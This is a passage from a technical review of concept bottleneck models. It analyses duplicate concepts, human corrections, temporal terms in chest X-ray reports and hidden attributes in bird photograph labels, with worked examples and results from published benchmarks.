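As a further check, Tapli and colleagues mixed bird attributes (75%) with random strings (25%) and removed terms one at a time. One procedure always chose the term whose removal lowered the entropy most, and the other chose terms at random, with results averaged over ten runs. They report that 17.9% of the terms removed by the first procedure were random strings, compared with 13.7% for random removal.

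The second figure can't mean what the sentence says. Random removal from a list that is one-quarter random strings should remove about 25% random strings, however long it continues, and ten runs make a shortfall to 13.7% very unlikely. The percentages probably refer to the random strings instead, so that random removal had eliminated 13.7% of them. It would then have removed about 13.7% of the whole list. If the entropy procedure removed equally many terms, random strings made up

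$$\frac{0.179 \times 0.25}{0.137} \approx 33\%$$

of its removals. That is better than the 25% expected by chance, but two-thirds of the removed terms would be genuine bird attributes, and 82% of the random strings would still be in the list. The lower entropy that the procedure achieved isn't separate evidence, because it chose each removal to lower the entropy.

### A duplicate hardly changes the entropy

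The measure was designed to find irrelevant terms, and duplicates can be perfectly relevant. Ignoring the top-100 cutoff, suppose that a list has entropy $H$ on some image, and a researcher adds an exact copy of a term with probability $p$. The probabilities now add up to $1 + p$, so each has to be divided by that amount, and the new entropy is

$$H' = \ln(1+p) + \frac{H - p\ln p}{1+p}$$

Adding a copy of a term with $p = 0.05$ raises the entropy from 3.66 to 3.68, which counts as slightly worse. Copying a term with $p = 0.1$ instead lowers it to 3.63, so the list appears to have improved. The effect reverses at a probability of about 0.07. Both changes are much smaller than the gap of 0.84 between relevant terms and Roman law.

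Copying the whole list has a larger effect, but the effect does not identify the problem. If every term in the ImageNet100 list appeared ten times, the top 100 would be ten copies each of the ten best terms. Tapli and colleagues report an entropy of 1.751 for the top ten alone, and ten copies of each add $\ln 10$, which brings the total to 4.05. A list that is 90% duplicates would score well below both Roman law and the ordinary list of bird attributes.

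### Sharing one weight between two terms

Developers usually filter out close synonyms. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for instance, drops any term whose text vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a term already in the list. The penalty on the classifier's weights during training determines what happens to synonym pairs that pass the filter.

A classifier that decides whether a photograph shows a living room might give "sofa" a weight of 2. If "couch" is added as a concept with identical scores, any two weights that add up to 2 produce the same output on every image. An L2 penalty uses the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so training splits the weight evenly. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute values, which is 2 for every split without negative weights. It therefore doesn't determine the split,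 which may depend on details such as the starting values or the order of the terms.

Many bottlenecks combine the L1 and L2 penalties. De Santis and colleagues multiply the L1 penalty by 0.99 and half the L2 penalty by 0.01, which gives the even split a slightly smaller total penalty than the one-sided split (1.99 against 2.00). If the scores for "sofa" were 1% larger than those for "couch", the weights that keep the same output with the smallest penalty would be 1.49 for "sofa" and 0.50 for "couch". If they were 2% larger, "sofa" would get 1.96 and "couch" zero. De Santis and colleagues standardise the scores, which removes differences in size. But two detectors trained on near-synonyms will rarely agree exactly, and a slight advantage in predicting the class would shift the weights in much the same way.

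This makes importance rankings unreliable, because they can change while the predictions stay the same. Suppose "television" has a weight of 1.5. If the list includes "sofa" but not "couch", "sofa" ranks first for predicting a living room. If the list includes both and the weight is split evenly between them, "television" ranks first. If "sofa" gets nearly all of the weight, "couch" looks irrelevant.

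One published experiment seems to show that overlap does little harm. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) explains single predictions of existing models with a framework called UnCLE. A language model rewrites a film review so that it satisfies some concepts, such as an exciting plot, and violates others. UnCLE then fits an explanation to the classifier's responses. The explanation's fidelity is how often it correctly predicts whether the classifier will give a rewritten review the same label as the original. Adding one correlated concept lowered fidelity from 92.6% to 91.9%.

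That is reassuring about predictions, but it doesn't contradict the living room example, where a duplicate reverses the ranking without changing any prediction. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how the explanation divided importance between the correlated concepts. Those concepts were also presumably not identical, and UnCLE explains a finished classifier, so nobody corrects concept scores inside it. An exact duplicate would cause a different problem here, because about half of the random combinations would require the language model to write a review that satisfies a concept and violates its copy, which is impossible.

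### Correcting one copy

A main attraction of bottleneck models is that a person can correct a prediction by correcting a concept score. Suppose the living room classifier adds −0.5 to the sum of the weighted scores and applies the logistic function to get a probability. It wrongly detects a sofa in a photograph of an office, and a user changes the sofa score from 1 to 0. The table gives the probability of "living room".

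| Weights | Before | "sofa" corrected | "couch" corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa" 2, no duplicate | 82% | 38% | – | – |
| "sofa" 1, "couch" 1 | 82% | 62% | 62% | 38% |
| "sofa" 2, "couch" 0 | 82% | 38% | 82% | 38% |

If the weight is split evenly between the two copies, correcting one changes the total by 1 instead of 2, and the model still classifies the office as a living room. If one copy has all the weight, the correction works fully or not at all, depending on which word the user picks.

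Duplicated concepts also distort tests of human correction. If a test allows only one correction per image, duplicates make the model seem less responsive than it is, but this effect disappears when the test corrects every concept. The ranking of two models with different numbers of duplicates could therefore depend on how many corrections the test allows.

A test may even skip the duplicated concept. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, choose which concepts to correct by how likely a correction is to change the prediction. With an even split, correcting only "sofa" or only "couch" doesn't change the office photograph's label, so such a policy would not prioritize either if it were limited to one correction.

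### Robots with seven concepts or twelve

Skirzyński and colleagues built synthetic benchmarks because the usual datasets leave too much unknown. They found that 72 of 123 papers on bottleneck models since 2020 used the same collection of bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy and incomplete, partly because some attributes aren't visible in every picture. In a synthetic dataset, the researcher sets the rule that links concepts to labels, and can also vary how finely the list divides a concept, who chooses and labels the terms, how many labels are wrong or missing, whether the data are images, text or tables, and who makes the corrections.

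In one benchmark, a model sorts drawings of robots into "Glorps" and "Drents". The 7,680 robots differ in nine body parts, and the classification rule adds up the effects of several of them. The feet count only as pointy or flat, but each kind comes in five shapes. The training images contain six of the ten shapes, and the test images contain all ten. The table shows the accuracy of the basic bottleneck model before corrections and after replacing every concept score with its true value. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy.

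| List of concepts | Number of terms | No corrections | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule | 7 | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Six foot shapes instead of "pointy feet" | 12 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same twelve, labelled by CLIP | 12 | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Chosen by a language model | 12 | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 12 | 74.2% | 68.4% |

Corrections lift the bottleneck above the ordinary network when it uses the right seven concepts, but not when it uses the list with foot shapes. Four of the ten shapes never appeared in training, so all six foot concepts are false for 40% of the test robots, and corrections can't indicate whether their feet are pointy. Even with everything corrected, the model was right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others. The list's twelve terms are accurate and don't repeat each other, but they are too narrow. Three more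 elaborate designs, which pass extra image information to the classifier alongside the concepts, also didn't beat the ordinary network with this list.

The third row is more alarming. Its terms are the same as in the second row, yet giving this model the correct answer to every question lowers its accuracy almost to chance, which is 50% because the two kinds of robot are equally common. The two rows differ in more than one way, since the third row's labels came from CLIP and its model is a version designed for such labels. But Skirzyński and colleagues also tested the effect of rounding each of the model's own concept scores to 0 or 1. This changed none of the model's answers to the questions, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The classifier had been relying on the exact values of the scores, which is the kind of information that lets random strings work in the linear models.

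Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism for bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. If the score for "curved beak" actually follows the species as a whole, the classifier learns to use it as evidence about the species. A person who corrects the score by looking at the beak then enters a number about the beak alone, which the classifier still uses as evidence about the species. They didn't test corrections themselves, but the fall from 71.9% to 53.6% is what one would expect if this happened to many concepts at once.

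The benefit of a correction also depends on which concept is corrected. A simulated expert and a language model each gave the right answer for about 80% of the robot concepts. Across the first two lists in the table combined, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's achieved only 11%. With the seven correct concepts alone, the language model's corrections slightly lowered accuracy. Most of its errors were about whether the robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. In another experiment, a constraint on the classifier forced the weight for knees to zero. Accuracy before corrections rose because the bottleneck model could hardly detect knees, but the gain from correcting every concept shrank from about 8 points to between 1 and 2. An L1 penalty that gives zero weight to one of two duplicate concepts could mislead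 in a similar way if it removes the one that people can judge reliably.

A researcher could use the robots to test duplicates directly by listing "pointy feet" twice, adding a little independent noise to one copy, and recording the weights and the effect of a single correction under each penalty.

Under other rules, a duplicate can do more harm than halving the effect of a correction. In the second benchmark, the model predicts whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. If "row 5 is complete" appeared twice and the model wrongly marked both copies false, correcting one would not change the prediction, because the other would still make the model reject the board. A second detector with errors of its own would also add another chance of rejecting a valid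 board. When Skirzyński and colleagues made the digits harder to read, each detector lost only a few points of accuracy, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

Duplicates would be easy to miss in the benchmark's measure of saved work, which subtracts the average share of concepts a person has to check. If every rule appeared twice, someone who had checked 3 of 27 concepts might have to check 6 of 54, which is the same 11% share.

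### Removing a term that has substitutes

An expert can permanently delete a term from the model instead of correcting scores image by image. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested this on images in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The original model's top five terms for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". Six people marked the terms they thought the model shouldn't use. The researchers then measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that the model handled worst.

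Deleting the marked terms lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%. Retraining the classifier on the remaining terms raised it to 33.2%, but the classifier now relied on substitutes for the deleted terms. "Water" was now among the top terms for waterbirds, and "bamboo" had replaced "forest" for landbirds. Neither is an exact synonym of a deleted term, but both apply to nearly the same training images as the deleted terms, so the classifier can use them instead.

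Enouen and Galhotra's own method, CBDebug, changes the training data as well as the list. It uses the scores of the deleted terms to find images in which the background matches the usual pattern, gives those images less weight, and mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into some of them. Worst-group accuracy rose to 51.9%, but with a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions. The top terms for waterbirds, such as "duck-like body" and "orange eyes", now described the bird. The expert doesn't have to find every synonym for "beach", because an overlooked one is of little use to the classifier once the background no longer predicts the class in the training data.

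## Chest X-ray terms that compare two dates

Radiologists usually compare a chest X-ray with the patient's previous one. Treatment often depends on whether the fluid around a lung has increased since yesterday, so reports frequently use words such as "stable", "new", "worsening" and "improved". Developers take many concept terms from reports, and they train vision-language models on reports paired with images. The concept lists and training data therefore include these words, often with only the newer image attached. One example is "stable calcification" in the mammography list.

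Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched the reports of MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, for 18 keywords that tend to signal a comparison. About 76% of the reports contained at least one. "Unchanged" appeared in 29%, "stable" in 19%, "improve" in 10% and "worse" in 8%. The 76% figure overestimates how many reports make a comparison, because "change" also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine", which describe a single image. Bannur, Hyland and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing*, counted only reports with an explicit label for how a finding had progressed, and got about 40%.

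### References to scans the model never received

Programs that write reports from a single image learned these phrases along with the rest of the language. In one of Bannur and colleagues' examples, the radiologist's report begins by saying there are no previous images. The report a single-image model generated for the same X-ray begins with a comparison to an earlier study and describes "little change".

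Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove these comparisons from the training text. They edited 103 reports by hand and used most of them to train a small language model to label each word "keep" or "remove". The model cut the number of keywords across all 226,759 reports from 259,376 to 82,074. It removed 95% of the occurrences of "worse" but only 61% of those of "stable", which still appeared 9,191 times. A report generator retrained on the edited text matched expert-edited reports slightly better, with its best score on one similarity measure rising from 0.229 to 0.235.

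In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained the generator to avoid comparisons instead. They had GPT-4 rewrite about 20,000 reports to remove references to earlier exams, then trained the generator to prefer each rewritten report to its original.

| Further training | Lines per report that cite an earlier exam | Reports with at least one |
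|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 52% |
| Ordinary training on the rewritten reports | 1.28 | 56% |
| Preference training, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 27% |
| Preference training, double weight on comparing lines | 0.28 | 21% |
| Preference training, comparing lines only | 0.39 | 25% |

Ordinary training on the rewritten reports hardly helped, perhaps partly because GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references. The version with the fewest references also seems to have lost accuracy. Experts found a clinically significant error in 85% of the 33 reports they read from it, compared with 64% before the extra training.

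These methods change a generator's output. They don't help with a concept-based explanation if the dissector was trained on unedited reports, because the dissector will still have a vector for "stable", and that vector will match some images better than others.

### Models that take two images

Bannur and colleagues kept the comparisons in the text and gave their model the earlier image as well. They point out that "Pneumonia is improving" could describe any image of pneumonia without the earlier one, so it is a confusing training signal for a single-image model. Their model, BioViL-T, first turns each image into a grid of features. A transformer then compares the current grid with the earlier one, and the model joins the result to the features of the current image alone. If there is no earlier image, the model uses a learned placeholder instead. Of the 174,100 training examples, 118,800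 included an earlier image.

Bannur and colleagues also tested which words depend on the earlier image. They hid a word in a report and measured how well the model could predict it with and without that image. The earlier image clearly improved predictions of words about progression, above all "persist", "improving", "remains", "unchanged" and "residual", but had no consistent benefit for other kinds of words. The same test could help find context-dependent terms in a concept set before a radiologist checks it.

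The team released MS-CXR-T to evaluate such models. It has 1,326 labels for pairs of images, each classifying one of five findings as improving, stable or worsening. After BioViL-T was trained on labelled pairs, its accuracy, averaged over the three classes, ranged from 43% for pneumothorax (air around the lung) to 69% for edema (fluid in the lung). Guessing would give 33%. An encoder that had learned from single images, but received both images for this task, scored only one to five percentage points lower.

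MS-CXR-T also contains 361 pairs of sentences that either agree or conflict about the course of a disease. PubMedBERT, a general biomedical text model, classified 60% of them correctly, and BioViL-T's text encoder classified 88% correctly. If a dissector's text encoder is as weak at this as PubMedBERT, "improving effusion" and "worsening effusion" may get nearly the same column of similarities.

*CheXTemporal* (2026) adds the classes "new" and "resolved". It has 1,787 examples labelled by radiologists, each covering one finding in one pair of images, and 282,214 labelled by a language model that compared the two reports. Without further training, six vision-language models chose the best of five descriptions for each pair. They were right on 21% to 27% of the radiologists' examples. Since 37% of those examples are stable, always answering "stable" would have been right more often than any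 of the six models.

The models rarely chose that answer. They recognised only 3% to 10% of the stable cases, but five of the six recognised more than half of the cases that had worsened. The models may match "worse" to almost any image with obvious disease. If so, a dissector built on such a model could label a unit that only responds to severe edema as "worsening edema". Longer series don't seem any easier. *MI-CXR* (2026), a benchmark with X-rays from several visits, reports that current models struggle with all of its question types.

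### Predicting "stable" from one image

Whether a finding is stable depends on the earlier image $x_0$ and the current image $x_1$. A network that receives only $x_1$ can't compute this, but it can learn

$$P(\text{stable} \mid x_1)$$

which is how often radiologists write "stable" about images that look like this one. That probability can be informative for two reasons. "Stable" may simply be common, and stable findings may tend to look different from changing ones.

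Take an invented set of 100 X-rays that show fluid around a lung. The report calls the fluid stable in 60 of them.

| Fluid on the current image | Stable | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Small amount | 40 | 10 |
| Large amount | 20 | 30 |

A model that always predicts "stable" is right 60% of the time. A model that predicts "stable" only when the amount of fluid is small is right 70% of the time, and its area under the curve is 0.71. The second model measures the amount of fluid and has no information about change.

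In a concept bottleneck, the score for "stable" would be 0.8 for every image with a small amount of fluid. Suppose two patients have identical images today, but one had the same fluid last week and the other had none. Both would get 0.8, and a doctor who thinks the score compares the two dates would miss that the second patient's fluid is new. Changing the second patient's score to 0 may not help. As with the "curved beak" score for birds, the classifier would treat the correction as evidence of something else, here a large amount of fluid.

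Real models can also keep most of their score for describing change without the earlier scan. Bannur and colleagues measured how well the words about change in generated reports matched those in the radiologists' reports. BioViL-T scored 17.5 with the earlier image and report, and 13.7, or 78% as much, without either. *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (Ko, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used a similar measure for models that retrieve an existing report to fit an image. A model called ALTA scored 11.6 with both images and 9.0 with one, but BioViL-T's score fell much more, from 12.1 to 3.5.

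The base rates of these terms can be very uneven. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected 103,592 explanations of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, who reasoned aloud as they read the images. The explanations describe findings as stable 85,534 times, worsened 9,562 times and improved 7,691 times, so "stable" makes up 83% of the total. For "no finding", the counts are 23,070 stable, 139 worsened and 70 improved. A model trained on such data could do well on "stable" by recognising normal lungs.

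Some of these comparisons probably also refer to scans that are missing from the data. The images come from 45,272 studies of 18,046 patients, so 40% of the studies are the patient's first in the collection, but 84% of the explanations refer to time. Unless the explanations are spread very unevenly over the studies, many of those references must be in explanations of first studies. The readers could open the original report after about two minutes, and may have taken some comparisons from it.

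### Reversing the order

A model can score well on pairs in the usual order by relying on the most common outcome, for instance if most patients in the data get worse. Swapping the two images, without altering either one, turns improvement into worsening and worsening into improvement, while stable cases stay stable. A model that compares the images should change its answer to match, but one that relies on the most common outcome will give the same answer in both orders.

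Ko and colleagues turned this into a formal test on MS-CXR-T, again averaging accuracy over the three classes. The last three rows of the table are calculated for models that ignore the images.

| Model | Usual order | Reversed | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T, no training on labelled pairs | 37.4% | 38.4% | 11.8% |
| BioViL-T, trained on labelled pairs | 60.1% | 53.1% | 42.2% |
| BioViL-T, also trained with reversed pairs | 64.1% | 63.7% | 57.4% |
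| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Always "worsened" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Always "stable" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The first model does slightly better than guessing in either order, but it is right in both orders about as often as random guessing would be. The second model is right 60% of the time in the usual order, but it gets nearly a third of those cases wrong when the order is reversed. Training with reversed pairs removes most of the gap between accuracy in the usual order and accuracy in both orders.

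A model that always answers "stable" passes the reversal test on every stable case. Ko and colleagues found that training with reversed pairs from the start could make the model collapse into giving only this answer, so they added the pairs after a warm-up. They also caution that recovery doesn't always look like worsening in reverse, so swapping the labels suits some findings better than others.

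Sharma and colleagues ran an ordering test on X-ray series from patients outside the training data who had at least two chest X-rays. They presented each series in the correct, reversed and random order, with 100 cases per ordering. They tested CheXthought-VLM, an open model they had fine-tuned on the radiologists' explanations and on the image regions the radiologists traced while speaking. They compared it with MedGemma 1.5, Google's medical model, because it was their only comparison model trained on several studies in time order. The table shows how often each model gave the correct course, with 95% confidence intervals.

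| Order of the scans | CheXthought-VLM | MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% (89–98) | 59% (49–68) |
| Reversed | 87% (79–92) | 24% (17–33) |
| Random | 80% (71–87) | 43% (34–53) |
| Answers that mention a comparison, all orders | 90% (86–93) | 42% (37–48) |

CheXthought-VLM did significantly better in every order. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it uses visual features instead of relying on the scans being in time order. MedGemma 1.5's fall to 24% suggests that many of its correct answers depended on the scans being in the expected order. If it were tested only in the correct order, it would seem moderately accurate.

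MedGemma's scores could also have fallen because reversing the scans made the model compare them less often, without making its comparisons worse. Its three scores average 42%, which is also the share of its answers that mentioned a comparison. If an answer had to mention a comparison to count as correct, nearly all of its comparisons were right and most of its failures were answers with no comparison. CheXthought-VLM's figures, an average of 87% correct and 90% with a comparison, fit this explanation too. Separate counts of wrong and missing comparisons would show which explanation is right.

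The scores also depend on how many of the test series were stable. If 83% were, as in the radiologists' explanations, a model that always answered "stable" would score 83% in every order. The real share may well be lower, because patients with repeated scans are probably sicker and change more often. CheXthought-VLM's scores differ between orders, so it didn't always answer "stable". But results for the changed series alone would be much stronger evidence that it compares the scans.

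For a patient with two scans, a random order is correct half the time, so the random-order score should fall about midway between the other two. MedGemma's score of 43% is close to its midpoint of 41.5%. CheXthought-VLM's score of 80% is below both of its other scores. That could be chance, or it could mean that the model has trouble with longer series, where shuffling can make a patient's condition appear to alternate between improving and worsening.

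Reversing the scans also fails to detect one of the shortcuts that make "stable" predictable from a single image. Suppose a model uses only the last scan, and outputs "worse" if it shows a lot of fluid and "improved" if it shows little. For a patient whose fluid has grown, the output is "worse" in the usual order. In reverse order, the last scan shows little fluid, so the output is "improved", which is also correct. A test for this shortcut would keep the last scan fixed and replace the earlier one, for example with a scan that shows more fluid than the last. This should change the output of a model that compares the two scans, but it can't affect a model that uses only the last one.

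### Deleting, rewriting or supplying the earlier image

Deleting terms of change from a concept set has almost no drawbacks. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) uses 11 concepts, such as "mass", "enlarged heart" and "pleural disease", none of which refers to an earlier date. The network that predicts them has an average area under the curve of 0.80, ranging from 0.72 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) to 0.91 for "unremarkable". The obvious drawback is that the model can't represent change, which is often what a doctor wants to know about.

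The labels may still depend on comparisons. Rafferty and colleagues find them by searching the findings and impression sections of reports for phrases that a radiologist listed. They leave out the "Comparison" section, but the sections they search also contain comparative sentences. If a radiologist writes only that "cardiac size is unchanged", a search for phrases about an enlarged heart will probably find nothing, even if the heart has been enlarged for years. Such sentences are fairly common. In the 1,383 test reports that Banerjee and colleagues processed, GPT-4 classified 9% of the lines as meaningless without the earlier exam and another 26% as partly dependent on it.

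Rewriting preserves more information. GPT-4 turned "Consolidation has worsened" into "Consolidation is present", which can be confirmed from one image. Rewriting used to be expensive. Ramesh and colleagues estimated in 2022 that running GPT-3 on every sentence of MIMIC-CXR would cost $92,000, or $16,560 if a smaller model first picked out the sentences with comparisons. Deleting single words was cheaper but left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." Myronenko, Yang and colleagues later rewrote 100,000 reports with a freely available model for *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025). Their instructions included removing all references to earlier exams, and they acknowledge that the much longer rewritten reports can contain mild speculation.

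Rewriting can also introduce errors. One example in the instructions to GPT-4 changes "heart has enlarged" to "Heart is enlarged", but a heart can grow and still be a normal size. "Heart size is stable" can't be rewritten from the text alone, because someone has to look at the image to see whether the heart is normal. For their test set of 2,192 images, Ramesh and colleagues had a radiologist and two medical students make such changes. Rewriting also creates duplicates in a concept set. "New effusion", "stable effusion" and "worsening effusion" all become "effusion" and then need merging.

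Supplying the earlier image is the only remedy that keeps the meaning of these terms, but it helps only if the network under study also receives that image. If the network takes one image, its units can't represent change. A dissector with both images would identify stable cases more accurately, but any match with a unit would still come from something visible in the current image, such as the amount of fluid. Deleting or rewriting the terms is better for such a network.

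The main drawbacks of a network that takes two images are that it has less usable data and that reliable labels are hard to get. Using pairs excludes a third of the patients in MIMIC-CXR, because only 67% have more than one study. Radiologists also disagree about how findings have changed. An expert relabelled part of MS-CXR-T without seeing the original labels, and BioViL-T was wrong more often in the cases where the two labels differed. Ko and colleagues note that radiology has no shared criteria for progression across findings. Before using "stable" as a concept, a researcher would therefore have to decide how much a finding can change and still count as stable.

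## Concepts that one picture may not show

A picture can lack other things besides an earlier scan. If a bird faces away from the camera, the photograph doesn't show the colour of its belly. A yes-or-no label for "red belly" must then cover three states. The belly may be in view and some other colour (absent), in view and red (present and visible), or red but out of view. Nobody can tell from the picture alone whether a hidden belly is red or white, but someone who knows the species can still fill in the answer. The labels most often used to test concept bottleneck models depend on this kind of knowledge.

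### A correct colour for a hidden belly

The labels come from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one paid online worker marked which of 312 attributes the bird had, such as black wings or a spotted belly, and rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). The original data therefore show which attributes the worker marked as out of view.

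Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found these labels noisy, partly because one worker might call a belly red and another rufous. They replaced each photograph's labels with the majority vote for its species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. They then dropped attributes that remained in fewer than ten species, which left 112. Later studies mostly kept this procedure. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also used it, but notes that it can make a model less fair in some cases.

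Koh and colleagues acknowledged that hidden parts and differences between sexes and ages create exceptions to the vote. They used the visibility ratings only to simulate a person correcting the model, not in training. In that simulation, according to their appendix, they set every concept that wasn't visible to 0, whatever the species label. The table shows the result of each step for "red belly" in typical members of a species.

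| State of the belly | Label from the species vote | Usual label for the single photograph | Value after a simulated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view, not red | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| In view, red | Present | Present | Present |
| Red, out of view | Present | Absent | Absent |

In training, a red belly counts as present even when it is hidden. The correction then marks the same belly as absent, although the simulated person has learned nothing new about it. Not correcting hidden concepts would avoid this contradiction.

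The knee X-ray data in the same study have a related problem. Radiologists had assessed most signs of arthritis only in people who reached a certain grade of the disease in at least one knee. For everyone else, the data recorded those signs as zero, as if they were absent. As a result, the concepts could barely distinguish the two mildest grades, so Koh and colleagues had to merge them.

In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels in the bird data agree with the workers' labels on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the answers with the highest certainty raises this to just 84%. The overall figure is also inflated, because most attributes are absent from most birds. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 attributes and found that workers had marked the attribute in only 57.5% of the photographs where the species label was "present".

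Hidden parts can't explain all of the disagreement. In nearly two-thirds of the conflicts that Saralajew and colleagues counted, the worker had marked an attribute that the species vote then removed. Variation within a species, or a careless worker, better explains those conflicts.

### Recognising the species instead of the part

Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models matched the species labels on about 97% of pairs. If those labels match the workers' on only 82%, the models can't match the workers on more than about 85%. Some of the predictions counted as correct must therefore assign attributes that the workers hadn't marked in the photograph, or reject ones that they had.

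A model could do this without detecting any attributes. Every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, so a network that recognises the species could simply look them up. Koh and colleagues' ordinary classifier, which had no concepts, named the right species for 82.5% of the photographs. Suppose that a lookup table supplied the attributes of whatever species it named. All 112 would be right for those photographs, and some would be right for the others too, because confused species tend to look alike. If a confused pair shared 82% of its attributes, concept accuracy would be

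$$0.825 \times 1 + 0.175 \times 0.82 \approx 0.97$$

This doesn't prove that the bottleneck models worked this way, but their concept accuracy can't rule it out.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the species from the workers' attribute labels for each photograph, without the image. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. The attributes could support higher accuracy than 37.5%, because the workers made mistakes and a network can pick up shades and proportions that a yes-or-no label loses. Still, much of the bottleneck models' extra accuracy probably comes from cues that the attributes don't name.

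To find where those cues were, the team built a network in which each concept score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. They then checked whether the highest-scoring patch was near the right part of the bird. When the network was trained on the species labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network often used the head to predict the colour of the belly or wings, presumably because heads are distinctive. Training on the workers' labels gave more balanced figures of 59% and 46%, but the patch was still near the right part only 8% of the time for the tail and 4% for the legs.

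The team also blurred the relevant part in photographs and recorded how the scores changed. One of the models they tested was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Its concept scores run from 0 to 1, and blurring the relevant part lowered them by an average of 0.034, about twice as much as blurring a random area. The blur did affect the model's predictions, changing the predicted species in 19% of cases. Training on species labels rewards a concept score that hardly changes, because a bird keeps its labelled belly colour even when its belly is hidden.

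### A blue jay with a yellow crown

The SUB benchmark tests for the species shortcut by changing one attribute of a bird and keeping the rest. Bader and colleagues generated 38,400 pictures covering 33 of the CUB species and 32 attributes, in 768 combinations. Image generators handle such requests badly. A prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown may produce an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of the target species and one of a bird that could easily have the new attribute. In the early steps, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two pictures wherever these were similar, and later they let the pictures diverge. From 500 attempts per combination, they kept the 50 that another model scored highest for the new attribute. People then checked a sample and removed unreliable combinations.

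The table shows how often each model marked the new attribute as present, and how often it still marked the replaced attribute as present. The last column gives concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model and training labels | New attribute marked | Old attribute still marked | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, parts trained independently, species labels | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
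| Bottleneck, parts trained jointly, species labels | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained independently, labels per photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained jointly, labels per photograph | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| Separate network for each concept, species labels | 0.4% | 0% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding model, species labels | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

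The two models with about 97% accuracy on CUB marked the old attribute more often than the new one, even though the old one was no longer in the picture. This is strong evidence that they infer attributes from the rest of the bird.

Bader and colleagues compare the first column of results with a chance level of 50% and conclude that none of the models bases its predictions on the visible concepts. But 50% is a poor baseline here, because the separate networks found almost no new attributes and still scored 79% on CUB, presumably by answering "absent" nearly every time. The gap between the first two columns is more informative. By that measure, the concept embedding model responds to the change, though far less reliably than people do.

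This seems to conflict with the blurring test, in which a concept embedding model hardly responded. But blurring a red belly only removes evidence, so a model can still infer the color from the species, whereas a yellow belly is evidence against red. The two teams also trained their models differently. Saralajew and colleagues' model reached 95% concept accuracy on the species labels, compared with 81% for the one in the table.

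Vision-language models have the same weakness. Bader and colleagues asked six of them to choose among the options for an attribute, such as the possible crown colours. The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing. All six chose the old attribute 18% to 27% of the time, which is also more often than guessing would. A method that uses such a model as a dissector may therefore give "blue crown" a high score because the bird is otherwise a blue jay.

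SUB's pictures are synthetic, and a network may misclassify generated images that people find easy. Scoring the same models on unaltered generated birds would show how much of the drop comes from the generator. SUB also tests only visible attributes. A fuller test would pair each changed picture with one that hides the relevant part, for which the correct output is neither "present" nor "absent".

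### Nine signs in up to fifteen ultrasound images

In medicine, a body part that is out of view in one image is often visible in the next. *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis* (Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2023) presents a concept bottleneck model for this situation. The data are 1,709 ultrasound images of 579 children admitted to a hospital in Regensburg with suspected appendicitis, with between 1 and 15 images per child.

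The model predicts nine signs, and no single image can show them all. For example, the "target sign" is a pattern of rings around a fluid-filled centre, which appears when the ultrasound beam cuts across the appendix but not when it runs along it. Showing enlarged lymph nodes or stool in the colon may require images of other places.

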